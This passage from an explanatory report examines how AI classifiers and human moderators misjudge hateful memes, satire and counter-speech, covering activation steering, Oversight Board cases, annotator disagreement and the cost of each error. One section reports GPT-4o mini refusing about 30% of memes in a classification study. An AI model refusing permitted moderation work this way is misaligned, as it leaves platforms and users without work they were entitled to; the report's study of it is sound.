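Here *v* is the list of numbers added for that layer and *α* is its weight, both learned from examples. The constant *c* sets the overall strength, and the researchers chose it using memes outside the test set. This technique is called steering because the added numbers push the model's internal representation in a chosen direction.

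They learned *v* and *α* from 500 FBHM memes (the ten versions of 50 base memes) and tested on the rest. Training aimed to make the correct label more probable, and to make the model's first word of output as likely as it would be with 32 labelled examples in the prompt. The steered model then needs no examples in its prompt, which saves a great deal of computation.

Steering raised the fine-tuned Qwen-3's macro-F1 on FBHM from 46 to 74. By the same calculation as in the table, the model flagged 38% of harmless memes, down from 80%, and missed 14% of hateful ones, down from 28%. Putting 32 labelled examples in the prompt raised the score only to 49, and fine-tuning on the same 500 memes left it at 46. On the group of harmless memes that includes counter-speech, three versions of Qwen-3 classified 24% to 36% correctly with examples in the prompt and 66% to 70% with steering.

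About a third of those memes are still wrongly flagged, and the remaining errors included counter-speech and ironic praise. The method worked less well on another open model, InternVL-3.5, whose scores reached only 52 to 57. The method also needs access to a model's internal numbers, so a platform that rents a closed model couldn't use it.

The improvement may also be partly specific to FBHM. The same four researchers designed both the training and test memes around the same 25 functions, so Qwen-3 could have learned their conventions as well as something general about hate. Steering raised the model's score on Hateful Memes by only two points. Testing the steered model on real counter-speech from a platform would help show how much of the improvement extends beyond FBHM.

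FBHM's memes are constructed, all are in English, and two thirds are hateful, so the results can't show what share of a model's flags would be correct on a platform. The 4,500 test memes are also variations on 450 base memes, so the scores are less certain than the total suggests. The suite is more useful for finding which kinds of meme a model gets wrong.

### What an image adds

In plain text, the signs that someone is mentioning hate include verbs such as "called" and the order of the sentences. In an image, some of these signs depend on layout. No published test appears to cover screenshots of abuse with a rebuttal, or hate symbols that someone has crossed out, but a classifier could plausibly mistake either for hate.

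A system that starts by extracting the text from the neighbour's screenshot might produce "Send them home Somebody put this in our town group. These are my friends, and they are home." This text doesn't show that two people wrote it, or where one stopped and the other began. If the software misses the comment because it is in smaller type, only the abuse is left. A model that processes the image directly could in principle use the frame around the original post and the two users' names, but only if it had learned what they mean.

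The comment may not reach a classifier. If the original meme is in the platform's bank of known images and the matching system tolerates borders and added text, the platform could treat the screenshot as a copy and remove it automatically.

A poster for an anti-racism march might show a swastika with a red line through it. The line reverses the meaning but leaves most of the symbol visible, much as adding "no" to a sentence reverses its meaning and leaves the other words unchanged. Classifiers have had trouble with negation in text, and Perspective got only 3.8% right on HateCheck's test of harmless sentences such as "No [group] deserves to die". Training on Hateful Memes wouldn't necessarily help with the poster, because its benign confounders replace the hateful picture or text instead of adding something that rejects it.

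### Do safety filters block memes before a model can judge them?

General-purpose models can also fail by refusing to answer. In *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025) asked the model to classify 500 items from Hateful Memes. Of the 487 usable responses, 144 (30%) were refusals. When they resubmitted the images from those memes without the text, the model still refused 72 of the 144. They concluded that separate filters for images and text had blocked the memes before the model could process the two together.

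The experiment doesn't establish what caused the refusals. Selvanayagam and Kurti never sent the text alone, so where the model accepted the image, the combination of the two could have triggered the refusal. A message such as "I'm sorry, I can't assist" can also come from the model itself after it has processed the whole meme. The model may have refused some images to avoid identifying famous people, such as Leonardo DiCaprio, but that explanation fits less well for a photograph of a Pride parade, which it also refused.

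A platform would have to decide how to handle memes that the model refuses to classify. Treating them as "hateful" would remove harmless posts, treating them as "harmless" would leave up hateful ones, and sending them all to a reviewer could be a lot of work. Selvanayagam and Kurti counted refusals as "hateful" in their scoring. Their results table is supposed to exclude refusals, but its entries add up to all 487 memes, so the 104 false positives it lists probably include memes that the model never classified.

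Evidence on how often newer models refuse is indirect. Bhaskar and colleagues reported that GPT-5-mini had an accuracy of 74.15% on the 1,000 test memes from Hateful Memes. That would be 741.5 memes, so the model probably gave no usable answer for some of them. In Sharma and Patil's test, the published scores for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are consistent with each model having answered all 354 memes, but those memes were about COVID-19 and may have been less likely to trigger a refusal. Neither test shows how often a current model would refuse a screenshot like the neighbour's.

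## Why is satire hard to judge, for models and for people?

Counter-speech usually includes some sign that its author rejects the hateful words it repeats, as the neighbour's comment does. Satire often leaves that sign out. Nothing in the meme about geese explains that it makes fun of people who complain about immigrants, and an explanation would make it less funny.

Anyone judging that meme has to infer who it mocks. It is harmless if the target is the shouting man, but if the geese stand for immigrants, it compares people to animals. They also have to decide whether the poster shares the view in the caption, and the answer might change if the same picture appeared on a page that campaigns against immigration. Getting the joke also requires knowing the complaint about immigrants, and someone who has never heard it sees only a man annoyed by geese.

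A platform that misjudges whether a meme is satire can remove satire of bigots as bigotry, or accept "it was a joke" as an excuse for hate. The Oversight Board has ruled on memes that raise both problems.

### Two buttons and a Turkish flag

In December 2020, a Facebook user in the United States posted a version of the "two buttons" meme, in which a sweating cartoon character has to choose which one to press. A Turkish flag replaced the character's face. One button read "The Armenian Genocide is a lie" and the other "The Armenians were terrorists that deserved it." The joke is that the two statements contradict each other, because the second justifies killings that the first denies.

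In the case behind the Oversight Board's *"Two buttons" meme* decision, a user in Sri Lanka reported the meme and two moderators reviewed it. The decision doesn't mention any role for automation. One moderator found that the meme broke the rule on hate speech, and the other that it broke the rule against cruel and insensitive content. Facebook removed it under the latter. When the user who posted it appealed, Facebook upheld the removal under the hate speech rule, without telling them that the reason had changed.

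Facebook had assessed the two buttons separately. It didn't consider the denial a direct attack on Armenians, and its ban on denying the Holocaust didn't extend to other genocides. But it did count calling Armenians terrorists as an attack. It decided the exception for condemning hate didn't apply, because the sweating character could be condemning the statements or embracing them.

A majority of the Board disagreed and ordered Facebook to restore the meme. Considering it as a whole, they concluded that the user was criticizing the Turkish government in support of Armenians. People normally use the format to expose a contradiction, the flag showed whose contradiction it was, and the user had added a "thinking face" emoji, which is often sarcastic. A minority thought the user might agree with the statements, and noted that the user's appeal hadn't properly explained the joke. They accepted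 that satire can be ambiguous, but thought its target should be clear, and they wanted users to make their intent explicit in such cases. The majority thought this would weaken the satire.

The moderators had little to guide them. Facebook had dropped an exception for humour after a civil rights audit in 2020, and told the Board that it couldn't define "funny" in a way that worked at scale. It had kept a narrower exception for satire but hadn't published it. In *Comment Related to Armenian People and the Armenian Genocide* (2023), Meta still explains the removal by stating that Facebook doesn't allow hate speech "even in the context of satire".

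The Board asked Meta to publish the exception, which is now in its public rules, and to give moderators enough time to consult regional teams about context. The case also led to the appeal option described in the first section, which reached Facebook in August 2023 and Instagram that November, according to Meta's *Adding Context to User Appeals*.

### A police cartoon in the wrong bank

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon imitating the national police crest. It showed three officers beating someone on the ground, with the words "Bolillo y Pata" ("Baton and Kick"). Sixteen months later, Meta's systems automatically removed it because it matched an entry in one of the company's image banks. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) explains that this bank was for criminal organizations, so Meta removed the cartoon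 under its rules on dangerous organizations, not hate speech.

People made the original mistake. Meta requires two reviewers to agree before it adds an image to such a bank, so at least two had presumably misjudged the cartoon. The matching system then applied their decision to every copy it found. It could not detect that the cartoon was criticizing the police.

Users appealed 215 of the removals, and reviewers decided in their favour 210 times. The user in this case was apparently one of the five who lost, because Meta upheld that removal under its rule on violence and incitement. The successful appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but the cartoon was still in the bank a month later. Meta took it out and restored the remaining copies only after the Board selected the case. Meta wouldn't let the Board publish the total number of removals.

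The Oversight Board decided that the cartoon had never broken any rule, and recommended reviewing a banked image again when appeals over it often succeed. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* describes early tests of a "hygiene sweep" that uses appeals to find such mistakes.

In the appeals, reviewers reached the same answer about this one satirical cartoon 98% of the time, so satire isn't always hard for people to judge. It was probably much easier to decide whether the cartoon supported a criminal organization than to decide what the two-buttons user believed.

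### Holocaust denial that its author called parody

Also in September 2020, an Instagram user with about 10,000 followers posted a picture of Squidward, a character from the children's cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*, with a speech bubble headed "Fun Facts About The Holocaust". The "facts" were false or distorted claims that cast doubt on the number of victims and the existence of crematoria at Auschwitz.

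The Oversight Board's *Holocaust Denial* (2024) describes a post that stayed up after users reported it six times. Automated systems handled four of the reports. They either judged the post acceptable or closed the report without review, under a policy that Meta had introduced early in the pandemic because it had fewer human reviewers. People reviewed the other two reports and also left the post up. The first of these reviews was five days before Meta explicitly banned Holocaust denial in October 2020, but the second was in May 2023. The person who made that last report appealed, and Meta automatically closed the appeal under the pandemic policy, which was still in force.

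Meta removed the post after the Board took up the case. The post's author did not claim to be a comedian parodying the far right until after the removal. The Board found no sign of parody. The post repeated the usual claims of Holocaust deniers without exaggerating them, used a cartoon format that deniers often use, and included hashtags that seemed meant to attract more viewers. When other users had criticized the claims, the author had replied that they were "real history".

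Meta doesn't require reviewers to record why they find a post acceptable, so it is unclear why they left this one up. They may have taken it for a joke, missed the rule, or not known that the claims were false. The case is better evidence of how easily someone can claim satire afterwards than of moderators mistaking a post for a joke.

This meme and the two-buttons meme both use a cartoon and contain genocide denial. Much of what distinguishes them is outside the picture: the emoji, the hashtags, the author's replies, and knowledge of how people use each format. A classifier that processes only the image doesn't receive the emoji, hashtags, or replies.

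The Board selects which cases to hear, so its cases can't show how often such mistakes happen. In 2023 it overturned Meta's original decision in around 90% of its cases, according to the Oversight Board's *2023 Annual Report Shows Board's Impact on Meta* (2024), but that figure is weak evidence about Meta's ordinary decisions.

### How models misread jokes

*Beyond Accuracy* examines how models make these mistakes. The researchers asked LLaVA-7B, Qwen2-7B, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku to label 500 memes from Hateful Memes, half of them hateful, and briefly explain each answer. They then read the explanations for the wrong answers.

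The meme from the first section puts the caption "family trip in Mexico" on a picture of a distressed immigrant family. Claude 3 Haiku missed the irony, describing the meme as a family trip to Mexico and calling it harmless. Qwen2-7B identified a border agent and probable immigrants and noted that the caption was humorous or ironic, but it didn't recognize that the caption mocked the family.

When given a meme that mocked a child with cancer, LLaVA-7B, Qwen2-7B and Claude 3 Haiku all described it as humorous and labelled it harmless. They seem to have excused the meme because it was humorous, but the label should also have depended on whom it targeted.

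LLaVA-7B and Claude 3 Haiku also wrongly flagged a harmless meme that contained the word "Jewish". Both models' explanations cited derogatory or offensive language about a religious group, but the meme contained none. *Beyond Accuracy* attributes the error to that one word, which is plausible, but a model's stated reason isn't necessarily what produced its answer. Retesting the meme with that word changed would give better evidence, and the paper reports no such test.

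A model can label a meme correctly and still misread it. GPT-4o mini flagged a racist meme about Black children, but in its explanation it objected to the joke's standard opening words, which were about white people, and ignored the line that made the joke racist. LLaVA-7B's answers also depended on the prompt. It flagged a joke about the Holocaust when the prompt had no examples, but when given three labelled examples of other memes, it described the same picture as a harmless old photograph.

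GPT-4o mini did best overall. Without examples in the prompt, it missed 49% of the hateful memes and flagged 23% of the harmless ones. Qwen2-7B missed 66% and flagged 14%. These rates cover all kinds of meme, not only satirical or ironic ones. The four models are small or old, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do much better. But when Bhaskar and colleagues steered a newer model on FBHM in 2026, it still misjudged some ironic praise.

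Exaggeration, one of satire's main tools, can mislead models in plain text too. *Moderating Harm* (2025) tested language models on YouTube comments. A GPT model flagged "Can't sing for nothing!!!!" as cyberbullying, and Claude and Gemini flagged remarks that a user "ain't even real", an expression common in meme culture.

Measuring how often a classifier mistakes satire for hate requires memes labelled for both. *YesBut* (2024) labels images for satire and tests whether vision-language models can tell if an image is satirical, explain why, and choose which of two pictures completes it. The first task was especially difficult for the models. But *YesBut* doesn't label images for hate, so a model's errors on it can't be used to estimate how often satire would be wrongly removed.

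In *Beyond Binary Classification* (2026), a study of sexism in videos, annotators mark irony and humour separately from sexism, so the labels can distinguish sexist jokes from jokes about sexists. Labelling memes the same way would let researchers count the harmless satire that a classifier flags and the hateful jokes that it misses.

### What a majority label hides

Even that dataset would need someone to decide the correct label for each meme. Researchers usually ask several people and use the majority's answer. If ten people judge the geese meme and six call it hateful, its label is "hateful", the same as if all ten had agreed. A classifier that flags it is scored as fully correct, although four of the ten would object to the decision.

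Contested posts are common. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants disagreed in some way about 85% of the comments. Even when they all found a comment toxic, they disagreed about whether it was, for example, a threat or an insult. Similarly, both moderators who reviewed the two-buttons meme found a violation but cited different rules. A yes-or-no label would record their decisions as perfect agreement, yet the Board later restored the meme.

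Benchmarks often leave out the posts that people disagree about most, as Hateful Memes and HateCheck did. Satire that people disagree about is therefore probably rarer in these benchmarks than on platforms.

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, measured how much scoring a classifier against majority labels can overstate its performance. They used 1.8 million online comments, most of which had between four and ten ratings as toxic or not. They wanted to compare the classifier's decision with each person's opinion instead of the majority's, after first removing disagreement that came only from carelessness or a passing change of mind.

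They could estimate it because some annotators had unknowingly rated the same comment twice. Suppose that each answer has a probability *p* of differing from the one that the person would usually give. Two answers from the same person then disagree when exactly one of them is unusual, which happens with probability

*r* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

Among comments that 55% to 60% of people called toxic, annotators contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time. Setting *r* to 0.291 gives a *p* of about 0.176.

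The next step removes this noise from the vote. If a share *s* of people called a comment toxic, the estimated share who would usually call it toxic is

(*s* − *p*) / (1 − 2*p*)

A 60–40 split becomes roughly 65–35, so most of the disagreement about such a comment is real. If the share of dissenters is smaller than *p*, the method treats them all as noise and the comment as unanimous. Finally, the researchers drew ten opinions per comment from the corrected shares and scored the classifier against each one.

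They did this for a real classifier and for an imaginary one that always gives the majority's answer.

| Classifier | Compared with | AUROC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | majority labels | 0.973 | 83% |
| Real | individual opinions | 0.726 | 50% |
| Always gives the majority's answer | majority labels | 1 | 100% |
| Always gives the majority's answer | individual opinions | 0.734 | 49% |

The real classifier did almost as well as the imaginary one, so improving it further against majority labels would hardly have helped. The recall of 49% means about half of all "toxic" judgments were of comments most people found acceptable. A classifier that makes one decision for everyone can't satisfy the people who made those judgments without overruling the majority.

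The imaginary classifier's AUROC of 0.734 is a limit for yes-or-no removal decisions but not for triage, so Gordon and colleagues aren't quite right to describe this AUROC as the best that any classifier could achieve. The imaginary classifier outputs only yes or no, so its AUROC reflects a single threshold. A classifier that ranked comments by the share of people who found them toxic would score higher, because it would place a comment that four in ten people object to above one that nobody objects to.

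The exact figure also depends on how the researchers estimate the noise. A second method, which looks for patterns in who agrees with whom, raises it from 0.734 to 0.806, and leaving the noise in lowers it to 0.697. In a check on 577 comments that the same person had rated at least three times, their approach moved AUROC about a third of the way towards the value based on people's usual answers. The drop is large by every estimate, but its size is uncertain. On a task with clearer answers, choosing which meaning of a word a sentence uses, always giving the majority's answer was still 99.7% accurate when compared with individuals' answers.

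A model can predict individual opinions much better when it can give a different answer for each person. *Venire* (2024) describes a system that predicts how each annotator would rate a comment. It reached an AUROC of 0.88 for individual ratings and 0.92 for the majority vote. Given the annotators' identities, it also predicted with 73% accuracy whether they would disagree about a comment. That isn't very reliable, but a platform could use such predictions to send contested posts to several reviewers instead of one.

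All of this evidence is about the toxicity of text comments. The drop could be smaller for a narrower question, such as whether a meme breaks a hate speech rule, or larger for satire.

### How far do written rules help?

Gordon and colleagues count every stable opinion as equally valid. That makes sense if a platform wants to know what its users find toxic. But if it wants to know whether a post breaks a written rule, a person who disagrees with the majority may have misapplied the rule.

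*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) calls labels of personal judgement "descriptive" and labels that apply a set policy "prescriptive". In a small experiment, three groups labelled the same 200 tweets. The first group said whether they personally felt each tweet was hateful. The second judged whether it met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines, and the third answered the same question with only a short definition. Agreement (kappa) was 0.78 with the detailed guidelines and 0.15 with the short definition, about as low as for personal views.

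This is a strong reply to the idea that hate is too subjective to label, because a lot of disagreement comes from vague questions. A definition of a sentence or two doesn't fix them. Training probably helps too, since the trained annotators of Hateful Memes agreed much better than the group with the short definition. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) recommends the prescriptive approach for content moderation, and a platform probably couldn't enforce its rules consistently without it.

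Detailed guidelines help less when people agree on the rule but not on what the poster meant. The Board members who disagreed about the two-buttons meme were all applying the same policy. They had the user's statement, 23 public comments and commissioned research on the political context, far more than an ordinary moderator has. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) makes a similar point about criminal law, where the rules are the most prescriptive but experts can still disagree.

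One such disagreement can cause several others. *ToxiREX* (2026) re-examined its annotators' disagreements about toxic comments and separated plain errors from disagreements that followed from an earlier one. The Board's split looks like the second kind. Its members disagreed about whether the meme mocked the victims of a genocide and about whether it fell under the exception for condemning hate, but both disputes depended on whether the user believed the statements on the buttons.

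More information about the poster can settle such a question, but it can also mislead. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) warns that background on a speaker may help annotators recognize that seemingly offensive words are harmless, or may trigger the annotators' own prejudices. In the Squidward case, the poster described themselves as a comedian, which would have misled a reviewer.

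High agreement doesn't show that a rule protects satire, either. A platform could tell its annotators to flag every meme that calls an ethnic group terrorists, whatever the context. They would probably agree almost perfectly, and a classifier trained on their labels could score very well, but it would remove the two-buttons meme every time.

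## What does each kind of error cost, and who bears it?

Suppose a platform leaves up the photograph of a Muslim family captioned "Send them home" and removes the screenshot in which a neighbour objects to it. The first mistake harms the family and other Muslims who see the meme. The second harms the neighbour and also the family, because the meme stays up without the reply that defended them.

### What a missed post costs

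A hateful post does harm mainly when people see it. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that Twitter users in 2022 would have come across about one hateful tweet every two days in a chronological feed, and a violent one every three weeks. Feeds that favour engaging posts probably show people more of both.

Research on how this affects people is mostly correlational. According to *Coping with online racism*, online racism explains some of the psychological distress among ethnic minority adults that offline racism doesn't. *Online racism, online mental health engagement, depression, and suicide risk* links online racism to depressive symptoms and suicidal thoughts among Black, Asian American and Pacific Islander adults aged 18 to 29, whether they are attacked themselves or see others attacked. Such thoughts may also lead to more exposure, since people who already have them may spend more time online.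 These studies don't estimate the harm per view.

The harm differs between posts. A meme that 40,000 people see will usually do more harm than one that 40 people see, and a call to kill people is worse than a sneer. But 40 views in the town where a targeted family lives may hurt them more than 40,000 elsewhere.

Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, tested whether exposure to offensive content drives people off Nextdoor, a network for neighbourhoods. Starting in November 2023, the platform hid posts and comments with a Perspective toxicity score of at least 0.70 from the newsfeeds of 50,000 members. Another 50,000 members saw everything. Views of offensive posts fell by 95% in the first group, but its members visited, read and posted about as much as the others.

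The trial was large enough to detect very small average effects, so it is good evidence that ordinary members don't leave because of a few offensive posts. It is weaker evidence about hate because Perspective's toxicity score measures rudeness, the researchers didn't report results for members of targeted groups, and they measured behavior rather than feelings. Exposure was also low to begin with; in an earlier trial on the same platform, members saw only about two reported offensive comments in a month.

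### What a wrongful removal costs

When a post is wrongly removed, the most obvious loss is the post itself. An appeal can restore it but can't recover the audience it would have had, which may be most of the value of topical satire. The Colombian police cartoon was restored more than a year after the protests it was about.

Removal can also bring a penalty. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) describes how Facebook penalized users when its classifier for violence and incitement deleted their comments. A user with no recent violations got a warning, and a user with one was suspended from posting for a day. A mistaken deletion therefore increases the penalty for the next one.

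The same study gives some of the best evidence on deterrence. The researchers used 412 million comments to compare users whose comments scored just above the threshold for deletion with users whose comments scored just below it. These comments are nearly alike, so differences in what the users did next probably come from the deletion. After a deletion, users posted less for a while. They also had fewer later comments hidden or deleted, and this decrease lasted.

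Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that deletions deterred people from breaking rules but not from commenting. This is a benefit when the people deterred had threatened violence. But the study doesn't separate correct deletions from mistaken ones, and it measures rule-breaking by what the platform later hid or deleted. If a mistaken deletion taught the neighbour never to quote hate again, the measure would show an improvement.

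How people react may depend on who removes the post. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, examined 11.8 million removals on Reddit. A sharp drop in posting was least likely after removals by accounts whose names suggested a bot, and most likely after removals by shared moderator-team accounts. This is mildly reassuring about automation, but the removals ranged from formatting mistakes to hate, and bots may handle more of the trivial cases. The study also doesn't identify wrongful removals.

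Wrongly flagging a post can also affect people who only see it happen. On one neighbourhood-based platform, both human users and five widely used moderation algorithms disproportionately flagged posts in which people described being targets of racism. In a follow-up experiment, witnessing such suppression gave Black Americans a worse view of the community and their place in it.

### Who loses harmless posts

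*Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (Haimson, Delmonaco et al., 2021) studied content removals among Black, transgender and conservative users. According to the summary in *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024), all three groups reported many removals. Conservatives' removed posts had typically broken rules on hate speech or misinformation, while Black and transgender users had often lost posts about their own experiences that followed the rules.

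Counting removals by group can't show whether a platform is biased, because one group may break the rules more often and another may have more posts removed by mistake. The evidence comes from users' own reports, which outsiders can seldom check, and some users may have misjudged whether their posts followed the rules. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, describes platforms' appeals and transparency reporting as largely opaque, in ways that can conceal harm to marginalized communities.

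Such a pattern is plausible given the errors classifiers tend to make. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) cites research in which classifiers labelled reclaimed LGBTQ+ language as hateful. Chance and Chang point out that reclaiming a slur builds solidarity within a group but doesn't make the word harmless when others use it, so a platform can't simply allow the word. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an audit of the automatic filter on the streaming platform Twitch, found that nearly 73% of the wrongful flags in one dataset were on texts that contained profanity. People can also exploit moderation by organizing campaigns to report someone's posts.

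Gligorić and colleagues argue that removing counter-speech takes away a chance to correct a false claim and risks censoring the people whom hate already harms most. A rule meant to protect a group can silence its members while the original attack stays online.

### Does counter-speech reduce hate?

How much a platform loses by removing a rebuttal depends partly on what rebuttals achieve. Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025) tested this in an experiment, reported in *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups reduces hate*. They found 2,102 xenophobic tweets by users in the United States and randomly assigned the senders to receive no reply or one of four kinds of public reply. One kind only expressed disapproval. The other three asked senders to imagine a minority's experience, compare it with their own experience of being attacked online, or read about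 what someone had been through.

| | No reply | Disapproval | Replies about the minority's perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who deleted the tweet | 5.1% | 6.6% | 8.7% |
| Average likes for the tweet | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Xenophobic share of the sender's later tweets | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The only well-established effect of the perspective replies is about one extra deletion for every 28 replies. The drop in likes is less certain after correcting for testing several outcomes, and it is partly because deleted tweets can't collect more likes. The differences in later tweets could be due to chance. Of the senders' 418 responses, 13 were apologetic, while 180 repeated the xenophobic message or attacked the account that had replied.

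In an earlier experiment with 1,350 Twitter users, replies appealing to empathy slightly reduced later xenophobic posts, while humour and warnings about consequences had no consistent effect. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions*, an observational study of more than 130,000 discussions on German Twitter, found that plain opinions without insults were followed by the least hate, but that sarcasm could also help, especially where organized extremist groups were active. A review, *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (2023), concludes that results depend heavily on the speaker, the target and the study's design, and that some studies find counter-speech encourages more hate. According to Hickey and colleagues, most of the research covers only the platform X and mainly examines replies to racism.

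When a platform wrongly removes counter-speech, the person who wrote it loses something, and the people under attack can no longer see that somebody took their side. It also leaves slightly more hate online, with about one more hateful tweet staying up for every 28 carefully written replies removed. By that measure alone, losing one reply does far less harm than missing one hateful post.

### Adding up the costs

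A platform can combine error rates and costs in one formula. If it removes every post that a classifier flags, then on average

expected cost per post = prevalence × false negative rate × cost of a miss + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate × cost of a wrongful removal

A classifier can miss hateful posts, which then stay up, or wrongly remove harmless ones. Choosing between classifiers requires deciding how many wrongful removals are as bad as one miss, but it doesn't require putting a monetary value on either error.

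The next table applies the formula to the error rates that Herrmann and colleagues measured on memes. GPT-5.1 missed 17% of the hateful memes and flagged 22% of the harmless ones, while fine-tuned LLaVA missed 75% and flagged 1%. The prevalence of hateful posts is set at 0.29%, the rate Tonneau and colleagues found in tweets. Each figure in the table is the total cost per million posts, with one wrongful removal counted as 1.

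| A miss is as bad as | Remove nothing | LLaVA-1.6, fine-tuned | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 wrongful removals | 14,500 | 20,800 | 221,800 |
| 50 wrongful removals | 145,000 | 118,700 | 244,000 |
| 500 wrongful removals | 1,450,000 | 1,097,500 | 465,900 |

Each option is cheapest in one row. To find where the best choice changes, set the expected costs of two options equal and solve for the cost ratio:

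break-even ratio = (1 − prevalence) / prevalence × difference in false positive rates / difference in false negative rates

The break-even ratio for GPT-5.1 and LLaVA is 344 × 0.21 / 0.58, or about 124, so GPT-5.1 is better only if a miss is worse than about 124 wrongful removals. Removing nothing has a false positive rate of 0% and a false negative rate of 100%, so its break-even ratio with LLaVA is 344 × 0.01 / 0.25, or about 14. If a miss is less harmful than about 14 wrongful removals, removing nothing is better than using either model.

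On a test set where half of the memes are hateful, the 344 becomes 1 and the break-even ratio between the two models is about 0.36. GPT-5.1 would be the better choice there even for someone who thought a wrongful removal was twice as bad as a miss. The change comes entirely from the share of hateful posts, since the models and that person's values are the same.

These ratios depend heavily on the assumed prevalence and false positive rates. At a prevalence of 0.1%, near Facebook's estimate for 2020, they would be about 360 and 40 instead of 124 and 14. If both models wrongly flagged ordinary posts a tenth as often as benchmark memes, which is plausible, the ratios at 0.29% would be about 12 and 1.4. LLaVA's false positive rate is also uncertain. Over its plausible range of 0.2% to 3%, the ratio at which using LLaVA breaks even with removing nothing runs from about 3 to 41.

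The formula also uses an average cost for each kind of error, but two classifiers with the same error rates can do very different amounts of harm. Suppose that each wrongly removes 1,000 posts, and that losing a rebuttal is five times as bad as losing an ordinary post. If 300 of the posts removed by the first classifier are rebuttals, the harm equals that of losing 2,200 ordinary posts. If the second removes only 10 rebuttals, the harm equals that of losing 1,040. Similarly, a classifier that misses mild insults does less harm than one that misses the same number of threats. A platform that knows the error rates for each type of post can calculate the cost for each type separately and add up the results.

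### Deciding about a single post

The break-even ratios assume that a platform removes everything a model flags. A ratio below 14 is therefore a reason to reject that policy for these two models, but the platform could still use graded scores to remove only the posts most likely to be hateful.

Suppose that a post has a 30% chance of being hateful. Leaving it up costs, on average, 0.3 times the cost of a miss. Removing it costs 0.7 times the cost of a wrongful removal. The platform should choose whichever is smaller, so it should remove a post when

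probability that the post is hateful > cost of a wrongful removal / (cost of a wrongful removal + cost of a miss)

Flores and colleagues state this as a theorem. They scale the two costs to add up to 1, and the best threshold then equals the cost of a false positive. If the errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is five times as bad as a false positive, the threshold is 1/6, or about 17%. The platform in the first section's example automatically removed posts that scored above 0.95. If its scores were accurate probabilities, that threshold would be right for someone who thought a wrongful removal was 19 times as bad as a miss.

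The rule works only with scores calibrated for the platform. In the earlier example of a classifier calibrated on benchmark memes, only about 9% of posts scoring 0.95 were hateful. With a cost ratio of five, those posts should stay up, because 9% is below the 17% threshold. A platform that applied the rule to the raw score would remove them.

### When a platform can do less than remove

Platforms can also label a post or show it to fewer people. Tonneau and colleagues recommend reducing visibility as a way to limit exposure while preserving expression. Whether this is better than removing the post or leaving it up depends on how much of the post's harm it prevents and how much of the harm from removal it avoids.

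Suppose, using invented numbers, that hiding a hateful post prevents 80% of the harm and hiding a harmless post does 10% of the damage of removing it. This multiplies the break-even ratios by 0.1 / 0.8. GPT-5.1 then becomes better than LLaVA once a miss is about 16 times as bad as a wrongful removal, instead of 124 times, and LLaVA becomes better than doing nothing once a miss is about 1.7 times as bad, instead of 14 times.

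Being able to hide a post instead of removing it also changes when removal makes sense. If a miss is ten times as bad as a wrongful removal and removal is the only option, the platform should remove posts with more than a 9% chance of being hateful. If it can also hide posts, it should hide those between about 1% and 31% and remove only those above 31%. The platform then acts on more posts but removes fewer harmless ones.

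The 10% figure is doubtful. Hiding a post usually spares its author a warning or suspension. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that hiding comments had small and statistically insignificant effects on their authors' later behavior, so hiding doesn't seem to deter people much. But a filter that removes 95% of a hateful meme's views can do the same to a rebuttal. For someone who mainly wanted to be heard, hiding does almost as much harm as removal, and the break-even ratios barely change. In Nextdoor's first trial, members could switch a filter off to see every comment, but they did so less than 1% of the times the option appeared. An author who doesn't know about the filter also can't appeal.

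The Nextdoor trials don't settle how much this matters because they randomly assigned readers rather than authors, so an author's filtered post remained visible to readers in the other group.

People can still see a labeled post, so wrongly labeling a harmless post should hurt the poster less than removing it, although a hate warning on a rebuttal could still embarrass its author. Labeling a hateful post would presumably also prevent less harm than removing it.

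### What ratio would people choose?

Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (2023), in *How do you feel?*, tried to measure how bad each kind of error is by asking social media users. In their main survey, 136 people rated an imaginary platform's decisions about 40 tweets. Half of them could use any numbers they liked, giving twice the number to a decision they felt twice as strongly about. After scaling, a missed hateful tweet scored −28 and a wrongly flagged harmless one −17, so users rated a miss about 1.7 times as bad. The other half used an ordinary 100-point scale and rated a miss 1.2 times as bad. Both results contradict the paper's statement that users would rather put up with hate than see an innocent person punished.

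The respondents also gave positive scores to correct decisions, 18 for catching hate and 36 for leaving a harmless tweet alone. If each error is measured by the difference between the scores for the right and wrong decisions, a wrongful flag is slightly worse than a miss, at 53 against 46. Which error looks worse therefore depends on whether leaving a harmless post alone counts as a benefit or as something people can take for granted.

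Either way, the ratio is far below 14, so by these respondents' values, removing nothing would be better than removing everything that LLaVA or GPT-5.1 flags. The survey is weak evidence for this conclusion because it was small and respondents judged other people's tweets. Someone who had been attacked, or had lost an account, might answer differently.

The ratio also varies between groups. In *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026), people decided whether to remove the same comments. Asian participants wanted removal 39% of the time, Black participants 35% and Hispanic participants 33%. Women and lesbian, gay and bisexual participants also wanted removal a little more often than others. Women and Asian participants didn't rate the comments as more toxic, so they apparently had a lower threshold for removing equally toxic comments. If a platform based its ratio on the average user, the ratio would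 be a worse fit for the people attacked most often.

### The dispute over the ratio

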